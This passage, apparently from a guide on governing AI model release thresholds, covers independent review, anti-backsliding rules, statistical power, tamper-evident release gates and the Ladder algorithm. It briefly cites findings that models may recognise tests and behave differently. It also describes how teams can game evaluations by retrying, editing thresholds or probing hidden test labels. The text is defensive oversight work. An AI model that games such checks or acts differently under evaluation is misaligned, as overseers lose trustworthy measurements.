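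The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Auditors might have become more truthful because plants could no longer dismiss them, because a back-check might expose them, or because the higher fee made the job worth keeping. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few per group for clear results. Duflo and colleagues offer some non-experimental evidence that the second-year accuracy pay helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

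In Gujarat, the law set the pollution limits, but the plants chose and paid the auditors who filed false reports. If an AI company gives the threshold to an outside owner but lets the building team choose and pay the testers, it recreates Gujarat's old system. The owner therefore needs to control both the threshold and who tests the model.

### Builders propose, outsiders approve

Builders often object that an outsider doesn't know enough to set a sensible threshold. The objection is serious because the Brazilian team described earlier discovered most of its requirements through its own experiments. The Federal Reserve and OCC also recognised the problem, calling a model's developer an important source of information, but not one that a bank could treat as objective or rely on alone.

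A company can use the builders' knowledge without giving them the final decision. The building team drafts the threshold, or a change to it, and submits its evidence. The owner approves the draft, refuses it or sends it back with questions, and the old threshold stays in force until the owner approves a new one. The owner needs less knowledge to judge a written argument than to design a test from scratch.

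The customer-service team, for example, could lift its model just over the 90% cut-off by removing seven faulty questions. The threshold's owner doesn't need to know how to train a model to ask how earlier models score on the corrected test. If those models also gain about three points, the owner can accept the corrections and raise the cut-off to 93%, which the new model would still fail.

An owner who knows too little can still be fooled by a clever argument or refuse a good one. The building team will protest a wrongly refused change the same day, but a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed until customers are using the model. An unsure owner therefore has a reason to say yes, and the best protection is enough technical skill to say no with confidence.

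Outsiders can also notice things that builders miss. NASA, which runs a programme of independent software checks, reports that problems appeared in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operation, even though its best engineers had worked on both. Analysts with new methods and perspectives then found more, some of them potentially dangerous to the crew. NASA is describing the value of its own programme, but the explanation is plausible, since newcomers are less likely to share the builders' assumptions. But outsiders have to look at the system itself. Owners who read only the builders' proposals will rarely notice a missing test, so they need the power to commission their own.

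### Dividing the jobs, even in a small firm

The table separates the five jobs for a company with enough staff, then adapts them to a firm of six people.

| Job | Who may do it | Who may not | In a firm of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a threshold or a change | Anyone with evidence | Nobody is excluded | The engineers who built the model |
| Approve it | The threshold owner | The building team | An outside adviser on a fixed fee |
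| Measure the model | Testers chosen by the owner | The building team, except for practice runs | The engineers, with surprise repeats by the adviser |
| Grant a waiver | A named executive outside the building team | The building team | The founder, in writing, with a copy to the adviser |
| Audit the arrangement | Someone who does none of the other jobs | Anyone whose work is under audit | A large customer's risk staff |

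Suppose the small firm sells a fraud model to banks. Two engineers build it, and all six people at the firm own shares and need the next contract. None of them is independent in any useful sense, so the firm has to look outside, as IEC expected some firms would. It could pay an engineer from another company for a few days each year. This adviser would keep a copy of the threshold and the test questions, so the firm's engineers couldn't change either unnoticed.

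The adviser can't repeat every test but could repeat one in five at random, which matches the 20% chance of a back-check that Gujarat's auditors faced. If the adviser always recognises a false result, an engineer who fakes one result has a 20% chance of being caught, and an engineer who fakes five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). The engineers can keep running the tests themselves, and the checks don't take too much of the adviser's time.

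Audit is easier to arrange because some customers have to examine the model anyway. The PRA, for example, expects a bank to satisfy itself that a model it buys has passed validation to the bank's own standards. But the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that outsiders need time to learn a company's data and systems, and that someone inside must be able to understand and evaluate their work.

The main weakness is that the founder can dismiss the adviser or waive the threshold. A fixed-term contract, paid in advance, makes dismissal less attractive. The founder could still release a failing model, but only by signing a waiver that the adviser and the customer's auditors can read. That is probably enough for a fraud model, but a small firm that trains a model with dangerous capabilities would need someone outside the firm with the power to stop the release.

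### Capture, shared bosses and shared bonuses

Even a well-placed reviewer can lose independence over time through *capture*, which means coming to see a question as the people under review see it, often without any dishonesty. A threshold owner who talks to the building team every day, relies on it for information and hopes to join it one day will probably find its arguments increasingly reasonable. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try.

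Rotating reviewers, the usual remedy, may help, but a new reviewer with the same incentives could soon behave like the last one. In Gujarat, auditors filed false reports despite a three-year limit on working for the same plant. They changed their behaviour only when researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

A boss who oversees both the building team and the threshold owner can undermine the owner without overruling a decision. A vice-president whose bonus depends on the launch, for example, can cut the owner's budget, write the owner a poor appraisal or move the owner to another job. In most companies the two reporting lines meet at or below the chief executive, which may not be high enough. At JPMorgan, the chief executive and the chief risk officer together raised the bank-wide VaR limit. The PRA deals with this by giving validators access to the board.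 An AI developer's internal safety body needs a similar way to bypass the executives who want the release.

Pay can create the same conflict even when the threshold's owner works in a separate department from the building team. An owner whose bonus depends on company revenue has a reason to approve a doubtful model, whoever their manager is. Shares are harder to deal with, because young AI companies often pay staff partly in stock. If the threshold's owner holds shares worth $1 million and a delayed launch would take 5% off the company's value, refusing the model would cost them $50,000. The company could pay the owner in cash instead, or appoint someone from outside.

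The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were. A company that paid reviewers for each model they rejected would get too many rejections. Gujarat's scheme avoided this problem by rewarding auditors whose readings matched a second measurement, so they gained nothing by exaggerating the pollution. A company could similarly compare each approved model's test score with its performance after release, though this might take months.

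Independence within one company can still be useful. A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams at a credit rating agency that both judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This is a single agency in another industry, but it suggests that people with the same employer can reach different judgments when their jobs give them different incentives.

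### Can an AI model be an independent reviewer?

If a building team uses an AI model to write test questions, mark answers or look for faults in code, the threshold owner cannot get an independent review by asking the same model whether the tests are good enough. Both engineering standards have rules for software tools that address a similar problem. IEC requires a safety assessment to cover the tools used in design and assessment. Under IEEE, reviewers may share some tools with developers but should test those tools first, because an error in a tool could hide an error in the software. These rules were meant for products such as compilers, which turn source code into programs, so they apply to AI reviewers only by analogy.

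The danger is that the two checks will miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. If the second check misses 70% of the faults that got past the first, 7% will get past both. If the second check uses the same model as the first and repeats all its mistakes, 10% will get past both, so the second check adds nothing.

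Starting a fresh copy of the model removes its record of the earlier work but not its blind spots. A model from another company may have different ones, although similar training data could give the two models some blind spots in common. The owner can measure this overlap by testing both models on faults the company has already found and fixed. Suppose the building team's model misses ten of 50 such faults. If a second model catches 44 of the 50 but only four of those ten, it adds just four catches despite scoring 88%.

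The threshold owner should also choose the reviewing model, write its instructions, fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result. If the building team writes the instructions, it can steer the review. If it can run the review repeatedly and submit only the favourable result, it has the same advantage as a team that retries a test until it passes.

Under those conditions, an AI model can be a useful tool for an independent reviewer, especially in a small firm. But it can't meet the bank regulators' standard by itself, because the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describe effective challenge as the work of individuals with the standing and influence to bring about change. An AI model can report that a threshold is too weak, but a person with authority has to refuse the promotion and be accountable for the decision.

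## How a scheduled review of thresholds works

Suppose the online shop puts someone outside the team that builds its fraud model in charge of the model's threshold, and that person reviews it every January and July. At the July review, they have to decide whether the threshold is still a good one, not whether the latest model meets it.

Drug manufacturers review the computer systems that run their production in a similar way. *Maintaining Laboratory Computer Validation* quotes European rules under which companies periodically evaluate these systems, looking at incidents and deviations among other things. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published more detailed draft rules in July 2025. By mid-2026 the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments but had not yet reviewed them in detail, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The final text may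 therefore differ, but the draft is still a useful checklist for an AI company.

### The records the owner needs

The owner needs four records covering the period since the last review: every change to the threshold, every attempt to pass it, every waiver, and every incident involving a model after its release.

PIC/S wants reviewers to assess the combined effect of many changes, and to compare the system's actual settings with the documented ones to find changes that nobody approved. Suppose the shop's team has made three reasonable edits to the rule since January. It replaced the test payments with newer ones, dropped a few with doubtful labels, and raised the permitted false alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%. The owner runs three older models under the January rule and the current one, with these invented results.

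| Older model | Score under January's rule | Score under July's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88.1 (fail) | 90.4 (pass) |
| B | 90.6 (pass) | 92.7 (pass) |
| C | 86.9 (fail) | 89.0 (fail) |

The cut-off is still 90, but scores have risen by about two points, and a model the shop rejected would now pass. The owner can undo the edits or raise the cut-off to 92, which gives the same three verdicts as in January. The owner can do neither unless the shop has kept its old models and test sets. Running a model from a year or two ago also reveals slow drift that doesn't show up in comparisons with the last release.

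The record of attempts must include the failures. PIC/S says people who were not involved in the work should read the system's logs and look for repeated activities, among other things. If the team needed 14 attempts to promote three models, the owner can raise the threshold to account for the chance that some passed by luck.

Waivers are useful evidence because a company doesn't usually learn how a rejected model would have behaved after release. If several models released under waivers perform as well as those that passed, the threshold may be too strict. But companies tend to watch models with waivers more closely, which could also explain the good results.

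For each incident, the owner checks whether the test included similar cases. If it did and the model still passed, the cut-off may be too lenient. If it did not, the test needs new items, because moving the cut-off won't help.

### Whether the test still measures the risk

A test can become less informative even if it stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a study that found high or very high *saturation* in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. It adds that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently than they would in use.

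When a test saturates, every new model passes a quality floor based on it, so the floor no longer stops any release. Saturation has the opposite effect on a capability threshold, because every strong model scores near the maximum and the developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is below the dangerous level. The owner needn't discard the test at once, though. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts of correctly solved items still contain information about a model's capability that the score doesn't capture.

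The owner should also compare test scores with what happened after release. If models that scored 96 caused as many complaints per thousand customers as models that scored 91, the test may be measuring something that customers rarely encounter. A company that releases four models a year will have too few data points to be sure.

A simpler check is to see whether the test detects a difference the owner already knows about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for measuring changes in a model's behaviour. The method compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and also uses cases with a known effect. A threshold owner could test the current model twice and then test a deliberately weakened copy. If the results don't distinguish the weakened copy from the original, the test isn't fit to decide promotions.

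### Keep, tighten, loosen or retire

The review ends with one of four decisions. The owner can keep the threshold, tighten it, loosen it or retire it.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has a similar list for banks' statistical models. Under its *Model Governance*, a committee considers whether to leave a model unchanged, adjust it temporarily while the bank repairs it, recalibrate it, replace it or withdraw it. The committee meets at least once a quarter, and most of its members must come from outside the business lines. It has to justify its choice thoroughly, even when it leaves the model unchanged. A threshold owner should also have to justify leaving a threshold unchanged, because a reviewer who can write "keep" without giving a reason may stop examining the threshold.

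Retiring a threshold removes a barrier to release, so the owner should have a replacement ready unless the risk has gone. For example, a shop that stops accepting cheques can drop its test for forged ones without replacing it.

The team that built the model should attend the review and argue its case, but it shouldn't set the agenda. FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a set of procedures for US bank examiners, says developers and business lines may not write or change the scope of a validation, and calls this a fundamental control. Examiners also check that nobody has reduced the severity of a finding to let a model pass. The FDIC wrote these procedures under the older US guidance, SR 11-7.

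### Fixed dates and early reviews

When a company fixes the review date a year ahead, nobody can time the review to suit a pending release, because nobody knows which model will be failing then. People can still postpone the review until a launch needs it. The FDIC's examiners therefore ask why a validation is late, whether the reason is good enough, and whether senior managers or a committee were told about the delay. A team can also hold back a weak model until after a review that it expects to go its way. The schedule can't prevent this, so the company also needs strict conditions for loosening a threshold.

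Some problems can't wait for the next date. For trading and pricing models, the CBUAE wants exceptional market volatility to set off a fresh look at all modelling decisions. If any model suddenly gets much worse, the bank's developers and validators must discuss it promptly, and the committee or the chief risk officer may suspend the model. An AI company could use three triggers for an early review:

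- An incident after release that the test should have predicted.
- A new capability that the test was not designed for, such as the ability to work alone for days.
- Saturation, for instance when three models in a row score within the margin of error of the maximum.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses a level of capability as a trigger for updating the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI expected to make an update before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. A developer that relies on such a trigger has to forecast capability well enough to act in time.

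The company has to write down in advance what can trigger an early review, or a team with a failing model could find a reason to call one. It can remove most of the temptation by loosening thresholds only at scheduled reviews and using early reviews only to keep or tighten them.

### A stricter rule for loosening

For decades, US water-pollution law has made limits harder to loosen than to tighten. A factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits what it discharges. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) explains the "anti-backsliding" provisions, under which a regulator renewing a permit generally may not weaken its limits.

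The law's exceptions vary with the type of limit and include major alterations to the plant, technical mistakes in the original permit, and new information that would have justified a weaker limit at the time. Revised regulations, guidance or test methods do not count as new information. Even when an exception applies, a safety clause forbids any limit that would violate water quality standards.

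In an EPA example that resembles a promotion gate, a factory is allowed to discharge 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 100, and it asks for a limit of 100. New modelling shows that the river would meet its standard with a limit of 75. The regulator can relax the limit to 75, but the factory still has to clean up its discharge. Similarly, if a fraud model scores 87 against a cut-off of 90, the owner should work out what score the shop needs to keep its losses acceptable. If that score is 88.5, the cut-off can fall to 88.5, but the model still fails.

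An AI company could set three conditions for loosening a threshold. The first is written evidence that doesn't depend on the failing model, such as a fault in the test that also affected earlier models. The second is approval from someone outside the team building the model. The third is that the change doesn't apply to any model already being tested, or to lightly retrained copies of it. Otherwise the team could give the same model a new version number and start again.

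The owner can tighten a threshold alone. If the test has missed a danger, the new threshold should apply at once, even to a model halfway through testing. The builders can fairly object to a sudden change in an ordinary quality threshold, so the owner might give notice before raising one.

Many proposals mix stricter and weaker elements, and the people who propose them will tend to call them improvements. The owner can check whether such a proposal is a loosening by rescoring past models, as the shop's owner did. If any model that failed under the current rule would pass under the proposed one, the proposal is a loosening and has to meet all three conditions.

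A company also has to decide what happens when someone argues that a threshold was never valid. The EPA is in such a dispute over PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. In 2024 it limited six of them in drinking water. NRDC's *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead* quotes the law behind the limits, which says any revision of a standard "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection" of health. The EPA later asked a court to cancel four of the limits. Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War* reports that the community groups defending them called this an "end run" around the ban on weakening standards, while chemical manufacturers argued that the EPA might never have set the limits if it had followed the correct procedure.

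Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026) reports that the court refused to cancel the limits without a full hearing. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind the same four limits itself, arguing that it had set them by an unlawful procedure. *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, says the agency would face legal risks if it went ahead. An AI company can avoid a similar dispute by stating in advance that declaring a threshold void counts as loosening it.

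An obvious objection is that this process keeps bad thresholds in place. Many first thresholds are guesses, and some will be too strict. If the fraud model in service catches 84% of fraud and its replacement catches 89%, a threshold of 90% leaves customers with the worse model. A team building a model will also fight for a lenient threshold at the start if it expects every threshold to be permanent. *Antibacksliding*, a commentary on the water law, similarly warns that permit holders have to be increasingly wary of the limits they agree to.

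The rule delays some good corrections, possibly by months, but it doesn't prevent them, because a proven fault in the test satisfies the first condition. In the meantime, the company can grant the 89% model a waiver, which gives customers the better product, puts the decision on record and leaves the threshold in place for the next model. Five such waivers by the next review would be good evidence for loosening the threshold. To reduce haggling over a new threshold, the company can make it provisional until its first scheduled review, when the owner may move it in either direction on ordinary evidence. The provisional period needs a firm end date, because a team would probably want it to continue indefinitely.

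### The traffic-light test for bank risk models

Bank supervisors use a numerical rule to judge whether approved models work in practice. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, introduced it in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), and a version is still in force.

The rule applies to value-at-risk, the estimate of one-day losses that JPMorgan's traders kept under their limit. For this rule, a bank sets the estimate at the 99% level, so the loss should exceed it on about one day in a hundred. The bank compares the estimate with its results over 250 trading days, roughly a year, and counts the days when the loss was larger. An accurate model should have two or three such days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts the count into three zones and gives the probabilities on which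 they are based. The table compares an accurate model with one whose estimate covers the loss on only 97% of days.

| Zone | Misses in 250 days | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a 97% model | Multiplier for the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| Amber (yellow) | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

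The Committee rejected a single cut-off because no number of misses reliably separates good models from bad ones. A cut-off of five misses would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of models with 97% coverage. Raising the cut-off to seven would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. Supervisors therefore invite the bank to explain results in the amber zone before they act, and the presumption against the model grows with each miss. In the red zone, they automatically raise the multiplier or ban the model.

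The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also makes the count of misses hard to manipulate. A bank counts misses twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had left its positions unchanged, and reports the higher number. A day with missing data counts as a miss, and the bank must document and explain every miss.

A threshold owner could adapt the test to promoted models. Suppose the owner of the customer-service model's threshold draws 250 conversations at random each quarter and has people check the answers, counting any conversation with a missing log as a failure. The threshold was meant to ensure 90% correct answers, so the owner expects 25 failures. At that rate, the Committee's probability limits give a green zone of 0 to 32 failures, an amber zone of 33 to 43 and a red zone of 44 or more. In the amber zone, the building team explains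 each failure, and the next model might need a higher score. In the red zone, the owner starts an early review and restricts the model.

The owner is judging the threshold as well as the model, so it makes sense to pool results from all the models that passed under the same rule. Pooling also helps when models stay in service for only a few weeks and none reaches 250 days.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A bank knows its profit or loss by the evening, but a person has to judge whether an AI model's answer was right, and some failures surface months later. The Committee's probabilities assume that misses are independent, while a single fault in an AI model can spoil thousands of conversations in a day. The test also flags only models that underestimate risk, so JPMorgan's old VaR model, which its critics thought too cautious because losses never exceeded its estimates, would have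 stayed in the green zone.

The biggest difference from banking is in how dangerous capabilities are reviewed. A bank can survive two or three misses a year, but a developer can't accept two or three biological attacks, and a quarter without one is little evidence of what its model could do. The owner of a capability threshold therefore has to rely on tests before release and on near misses, such as attempts at misuse that the safeguards only just stopped. Also, an outside supervisor penalizes a bank for a poor result, whereas an AI company that uses the test internally has to penalize itself.

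### How many test items a review needs

The adapted test can also miss a decline in performance. A customer-service model whose true success rate has fallen to 87% will average 32.5 failures in 250 conversations, so it has about a 51% chance of landing in the green zone. A larger sample would help, and the owner can calculate how large it has to be.

Suppose the owner wants to detect a fall from 90% to 87% between an old model and a new one. The owner accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting the fall if it is real. If each model answers its own random set of items, the number of items per model is

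n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and z₁ and z₂ are values from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the 5% error rate and 0.84 for 80% power. The required sample is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or roughly 1,770 items for each model. With 200 items each, the smallest fall the owner could detect with the same reliability is about ten points, from 90% to 80%.

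The owner can manage with far fewer items by giving both models the same ones. Some items are hard for every model, and pairing removes that shared variation from the comparison. If *d* is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, the formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong | Items needed |
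|---|---|
| 20.4% (the models' errors are unrelated) | 1,770 |
| 10% | 865 |
| 5% | 430 |

A new version of an existing model will often get the same result as its predecessor on most items, so the smaller numbers are realistic. For pass-or-fail items, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test as the paired method. The test uses only the items that one model passes and the other fails, and checks whether they favour one model by more than chance would explain.

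Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula that also covers graded scores and repeated answers. In one of Miller's examples, a paired test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. Miller also shows that an owner who can't get more questions can sample more answers to each one. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The tester averages all ten answers instead of keeping the best, so this differs from retrying until the model passes.

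Many people who compare models skip these calculations. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors reported by typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, the owner needs four times as many items.

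A review based on a small test can find "no significant decline" even when the model has become noticeably worse. The owner should write down beforehand how large a decline matters and whether the test could detect it. If it could not, the reviewers should report that they don't know whether the model has declined that much.

### How often to review

The simplest schedule gives every threshold the same interval, such as a year. Outsiders can check it easily, but it reviews the thresholds for a model that recommends clothing as often as those for a model that could help someone build a weapon. A risk-based schedule concentrates reviews where failure would do the most harm. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators moved in this direction by letting the timing of validation vary with a model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. Patomak's *Banking Regulators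 Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the agencies removed the annual review requirement, though banks may keep one for some of their models.

With a flexible schedule, someone can decide what the risk requires while a launch is pending. The CBUAE lets the interval depend on risk but avoids this problem by requiring a bank to specify the duration and frequency of each step in a model's life "in advance for each model". It also sets maximum intervals, which are shorter for more critical (Tier 1) models.

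| Type of bank model | Tier 1: monitoring / full validation | Tier 2: monitoring / full validation |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard for retail customers | 3 months / 1 year | 6 months / 3 years |
| Value-at-risk | 1 month / 3 years | 6 months / 4 years |
| Rating of corporate borrowers | 1 year / 3 years | 2 years / 5 years |

Banks may review more often, but a bank that wants longer intervals should justify them, and the CBUAE will assess its reasons. An AI company should likewise treat lengthening the interval as loosening its review, because a faulty threshold could then do harm for longer. Anthropic, for instance, has lengthened the interval between its capability tests.

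These intervals suit banks, whose models may stay in use for years. A developer that promotes a model every three weeks promotes about 17 a year, so a faulty threshold could let that many through between annual reviews. Quarterly reviews would cut the number to about four, and monthly reviews to one or two.

Monthly reviews would mostly react to noise if a company can check only 590 cases a month, because it needs three months to collect the 1,770 for one side of an unpaired comparison. Each review is also another chance to argue for loosening a threshold. When a company releases a model every three weeks, some model is always nearing its release decision, so a fixed review date no longer keeps the review away from a pending decision. Most of the protection then has to come from the rule that a loosened threshold can't help a model already being tested.

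Such a developer could separate quick monitoring from full validation, as the CBUAE does. At every promotion, software would compare the threshold's settings with the approved copy and count the attempts. Each quarter, the owner would review the four records and either keep or tighten the threshold. Twice a year, the owner would rescore old models, check whether the test still measures the risk, and hear requests to loosen the threshold. A team that wanted an easier threshold might wait six months for that hearing and release eight or nine models in the meantime. It would therefore have to argue for a rule that applies to future models, without knowing how they will score.

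## Locking thresholds into the release process

A threshold owner has little authority if an engineer can change the threshold unnoticed. A company can prevent this with ordinary software controls. It can keep the threshold in a file that the team building the model can't change alone, test the model from an account that the team doesn't control, sign and log the result, and let only the release gate change the model's status.

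Most of these controls appear in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) revised the catalogue to make software updates more secure and reliable, but the changes it listed don't affect these controls.

### The threshold file

The file holds the whole promotion threshold, including the measure, the test procedure, the cut-off and a fingerprint of the test set. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Version-control software keeps every past version of the threshold file, with the author and date of each change.

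An engineer who wants a different threshold proposes the change and waits for the owner's approval. NIST calls this configuration change control. Software can automate it by blocking each change until the designated people approve it, recording what changed, and flagging proposals that have waited too long. NIST also mentions "change windows", which restrict changes to set times. A company could use them to accept looser thresholds only at a scheduled review.

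GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, doesn't let the author of a proposed change approve it, but the author could ask a teammate to approve it. The company therefore has to name the threshold owner as the required approver for that file. It also has to protect the list of approvers, or an engineer could add a friend to it. Another setting cancels an approval if the author edits the change afterwards.

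NIST describes dual authorisation for especially sensitive changes, in which two qualified people must approve and carry out the change. It suggests rotating the people who do this to make collusion harder. A company could require a second approver only for loosening a threshold, so that the owner can still tighten it alone. Software can help show whether a proposed edit loosens or tightens the threshold by rescoring old models, as is done at a scheduled review.

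### The test, the log and the gate

The building team hands over a finished model, and a separate account runs the test. NIST's control on separation of duties divides work among people or roles so that it is harder for anyone to abuse their access without an accomplice. A related control, least privilege, gives each account only the access that its task requires. A company might divide access like this:

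| | Building team | Threshold owner | Test account | Gate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold file | Read, propose changes | Approve changes | Read | Read |
| Hidden test items | No access | Approve changes | Read | No access |
| Key for signing results | No access | No access | Use | No access |
| Log of attempts | See own verdicts | Read | Add entries | Read |
| Model's status | Read | Read | Read | Change |

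The test account signs each result with a private key. The gate checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An engineer who changes a result to show a better score can't produce a valid signature for it. NIST discusses a similar protection for cases where one system decides who gets access and another enforces the decision, because someone could alter or forge the message between them.

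The log should make deletions obvious. Each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so removing a failed attempt breaks the chain from that point on. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident records at every stage of an AI agent's work, for similar reasons. NIST also says that the people who administer access should not administer the audit function, because they could misuse an account and then remove the evidence from the record.

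In pseudocode, the arrangement for a quality floor looks like this:

```
TEST ACCOUNT: run_test(model, project, stage)
    rule = latest approved threshold file for this stage
    stop if fingerprint(test items) is not the one in rule
    attempt = 1 + number of earlier attempts by this project
    add "attempt started" to the log
    score = measure(model, test items, rule.procedure)
    result = fingerprint(model), fingerprint(rule), attempt, score
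    add sign(result) to the log

GATE ACCOUNT: promote(model, stage)
    rule = latest approved threshold file for this stage
    result = first logged result for this model under this rule
    refuse if result is missing or its signature is invalid
    refuse if result.attempt > rule.maximum_attempts
    refuse if result.score < rule.cutoff
    set model status to "approved"
```

Several of these lines prevent specific ways of gaming the test. The test account logs the attempt before measuring anything, so a team can't abort a run that is going badly and hide it. It counts attempts by project, so renaming the model doesn't reset the count. The model's fingerprint stops a team from testing one model and releasing another. If the test crashes, the gate blocks the promotion because there is no result.

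A real gate would need two rules that the sketch leaves out. First, a loosened threshold must not apply to a model already being tested, so each version of the file needs a start date. Second, when a model scores above the cut-off for a capability threshold, the gate must allow promotion only if it finds signed evidence that the required safeguards work.

The last line depends on the model registry. Changing a model's status can trigger deployment, as in Amazon's registry, so the company should allow only the gate account to edit the status field.

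NIST's strictest version of such a gate is the reference monitor, a mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to test completely. The need for complete testing is a good reason to keep the gate's code short. Ensuring that the gate is always invoked is harder, because companies tend to have more than one route to release. In its advice on filtering data between secure systems, NIST warns that parallel routes create ways to bypass the filter. A lighter gate for "minor updates" likewise creates a way to bypass the main gate.

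*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a broader system of this kind, with gates for performance, legal compliance and environmental cost at each stage of a model's life. A model moves forward or goes back depending on whether it meets measurable thresholds. Catapang fixed in advance the criteria for judging the system, to avoid adjusting thresholds after seeing the results, but has not yet reported any results.

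### How repeated testing wears out a hidden test set

Retrying gives a team more chances to pass by luck, and the score from each attempt can guide the next. Suppose a team can see 200 yes-or-no questions but not the answers, and learns its exact score each time. It can submit a set of guesses, then change one guess at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 201 submissions it knows every answer and can score 100%, regardless of its model's ability.

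Few teams would do this on purpose, and they can't do it directly if the questions are hidden too. But a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score is slowly fitting its model to that particular test. The score then rises faster than the model's real ability, which is called *overfitting*.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) measured how much repeated submissions can inflate scores on leaderboards like those of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle's competitors submitted answers to a test whose correct labels were secret, and saw their scores to five decimal places. The paper simulated a competitor who submits random guesses, keeps every set that scores at least 50%, and combines those sets by majority vote. The kept sets agree with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

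With 4,000 secret labels and 400 submissions, this method should score about 57% on labels set by coin flips. A smaller test becomes unreliable after far fewer submissions. With 200 labels, 200 submissions should be enough to score about 71%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final submission scored well on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard but near 50% on 8,000 labels that were not.

NIST describes a similar danger with confidential databases, where someone can piece together secrets from many harmless-looking queries. It suggests limiting the number of queries and the kinds of answers the database returns. A release gate can do both by capping attempts and reporting only "pass" or "fail". Ten pass-or-fail results have at most 1,024 possible sequences (2^10), while ten exact scores have far more. But a team that learns only that its model failed can't tell how far short it fell.

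### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's solution is to tell competitors about large improvements and hide small ones. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps track of the best score reported so far, *B*, and uses a fixed margin, *η*. When a new submission scores *S* on the hidden test:

- If S > B + η, the Ladder rounds *S* to the nearest multiple of *η* and reports it as the new best.
- Otherwise, it reports the old *B* again.

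With a margin of two points, a team's first five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7 | 86 |
| 2 | 86.9 | 86 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 88 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 88 |
| 5 | 90.3 | 90 |

The second submission beat the reported best by only 0.9 points, which could easily be luck, so the team learned nothing it could exploit.

The best score can rise only about 50 times with a two-point margin, however many models the team submits. Every other reply repeats an old number. This limits the number of possible histories of replies, and so the number of different models that the replies could have led the team to submit. Blum and Hardt count those models and use a standard inequality to bound the chance that the test badly misjudges any of them. For *k* submissions and *n* test items, and scores between 0 and 1, they prove that

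P(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4k/η) + 1)

Here the error is the gap between the reported best score and the true performance of the best model so far, and *ε* is any positive number. A small margin makes the reports more precise but allows more of them, which gives away more about the test. With the best choice of margin, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

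(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

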